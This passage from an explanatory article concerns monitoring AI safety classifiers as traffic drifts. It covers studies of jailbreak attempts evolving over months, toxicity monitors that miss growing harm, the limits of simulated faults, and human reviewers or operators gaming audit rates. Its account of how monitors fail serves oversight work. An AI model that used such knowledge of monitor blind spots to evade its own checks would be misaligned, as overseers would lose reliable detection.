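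Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm and the repairs on only one classifier, using single-turn English exchanges and one attack at a time. A language model supplied the "true" labels, which agreed with human labels on 93% of items in this dataset. The probes need access to the classifier's internal state, which a company that buys its filter as an online service may not have. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they have not tested the system on changes in live traffic.

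### How far simulated shifts stand in for real ones

Few public tests use real traffic in time order, partly because providers can't share their users' messages. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembles a substitute from public sources, covering attempts to bypass chatbots' safety rules between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of these attempts at first and 5.5% nine months later.

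Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a toxicity classifier on online comments from earlier years and tested it on comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the share attacking people's identity rose by 3.3 points. The average toxicity score barely moved, and a monitor of the wording raised no alarm. This is evidence that harm can grow without label-free monitors detecting it. However, the wording monitor's threshold was so high that it raised no alarm even when Xin and colleagues switched to a different dataset. About half the 2017 comments in the test were toxic, so the test didn't reflect a natural mix of traffic either.

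*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) compares ten detectors on 16 datasets, including INSECTS, a set of data streams with documented change points. The INSECTS data are real, but the experimenters created the changes by controlling the temperature.

A test with a simulated fault can show that a protocol doesn't work, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it does. Testers have to think of the fault and usually simulate only one at a time, while real changes may affect the traffic, the reviewers and the filter in the same week. Stored messages also can't contain next year's slang, which is the gap that *Post-Audit Mirage* describes. The operator can narrow the gap by replaying its own past failures, such as the four bad weeks in the first example, in their original order. It could then run the protocol on live traffic for three months alongside its existing checks.

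### Failures that appear later

A protocol that passes every test can still deteriorate once people's work is judged by its results.

| Failure | Signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shape labels to meet a target | Rates settle just under the limit, and more "violation" labels become "no violation" on second review | Outside reviewers relabel every message that at least one reviewer called a violation, without seeing the earlier labels |
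| Someone drops or merges a group | The list of groups gets shorter, or "unknown" grows | Recalculate the report with the previous list, and make sure the non-overlapping groups add up to all messages screened |
| Reviewers drift apart | The third reviewer has to decide more often, or a rate jumps when the staff changes | Give all reviewers of a language the same reference messages every month and compare their labels |
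| Someone retunes the filter's threshold on the audit sample | The violation rate falls right after a change of threshold, then rises on new labels | Log every change, and judge it only on messages drawn afterwards |

Relabelling a random sample would be a poor way to detect shaped labels. Suppose language C has a true violation rate of 1.2%, and reviewers lower the measured rate to 0.9% by labelling a quarter of the violations harmless. A random sample of 500 messages would contain only one or two of these wrong labels. It is much better to relabel messages on which the reviewers disagreed. But if all the reviewers have changed their standard together, the change will show up only on the reference messages with settled labels.

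For reviewers who drift apart, as for model judges, simple agreement is misleading because violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 3% of messages but agree on only a third of those. They still give the same label to 96% of all messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each flag 3% of messages at random would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2% of them. The observed agreement is 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31, far below the 1 that perfect agreement would give.

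Retuning on the audit sample can push a filter over its limit even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the operator reviews 500 messages and picks the loosest threshold that lets only 5 violations through. Because the operator chose the threshold to fit these messages, the expected rate on new ones is 6/501, or 1.2%, and the true rate is over the limit in about six cases out of ten. Sandoval and Topcu avoid reusing labels like this by never auditing the same item twice.
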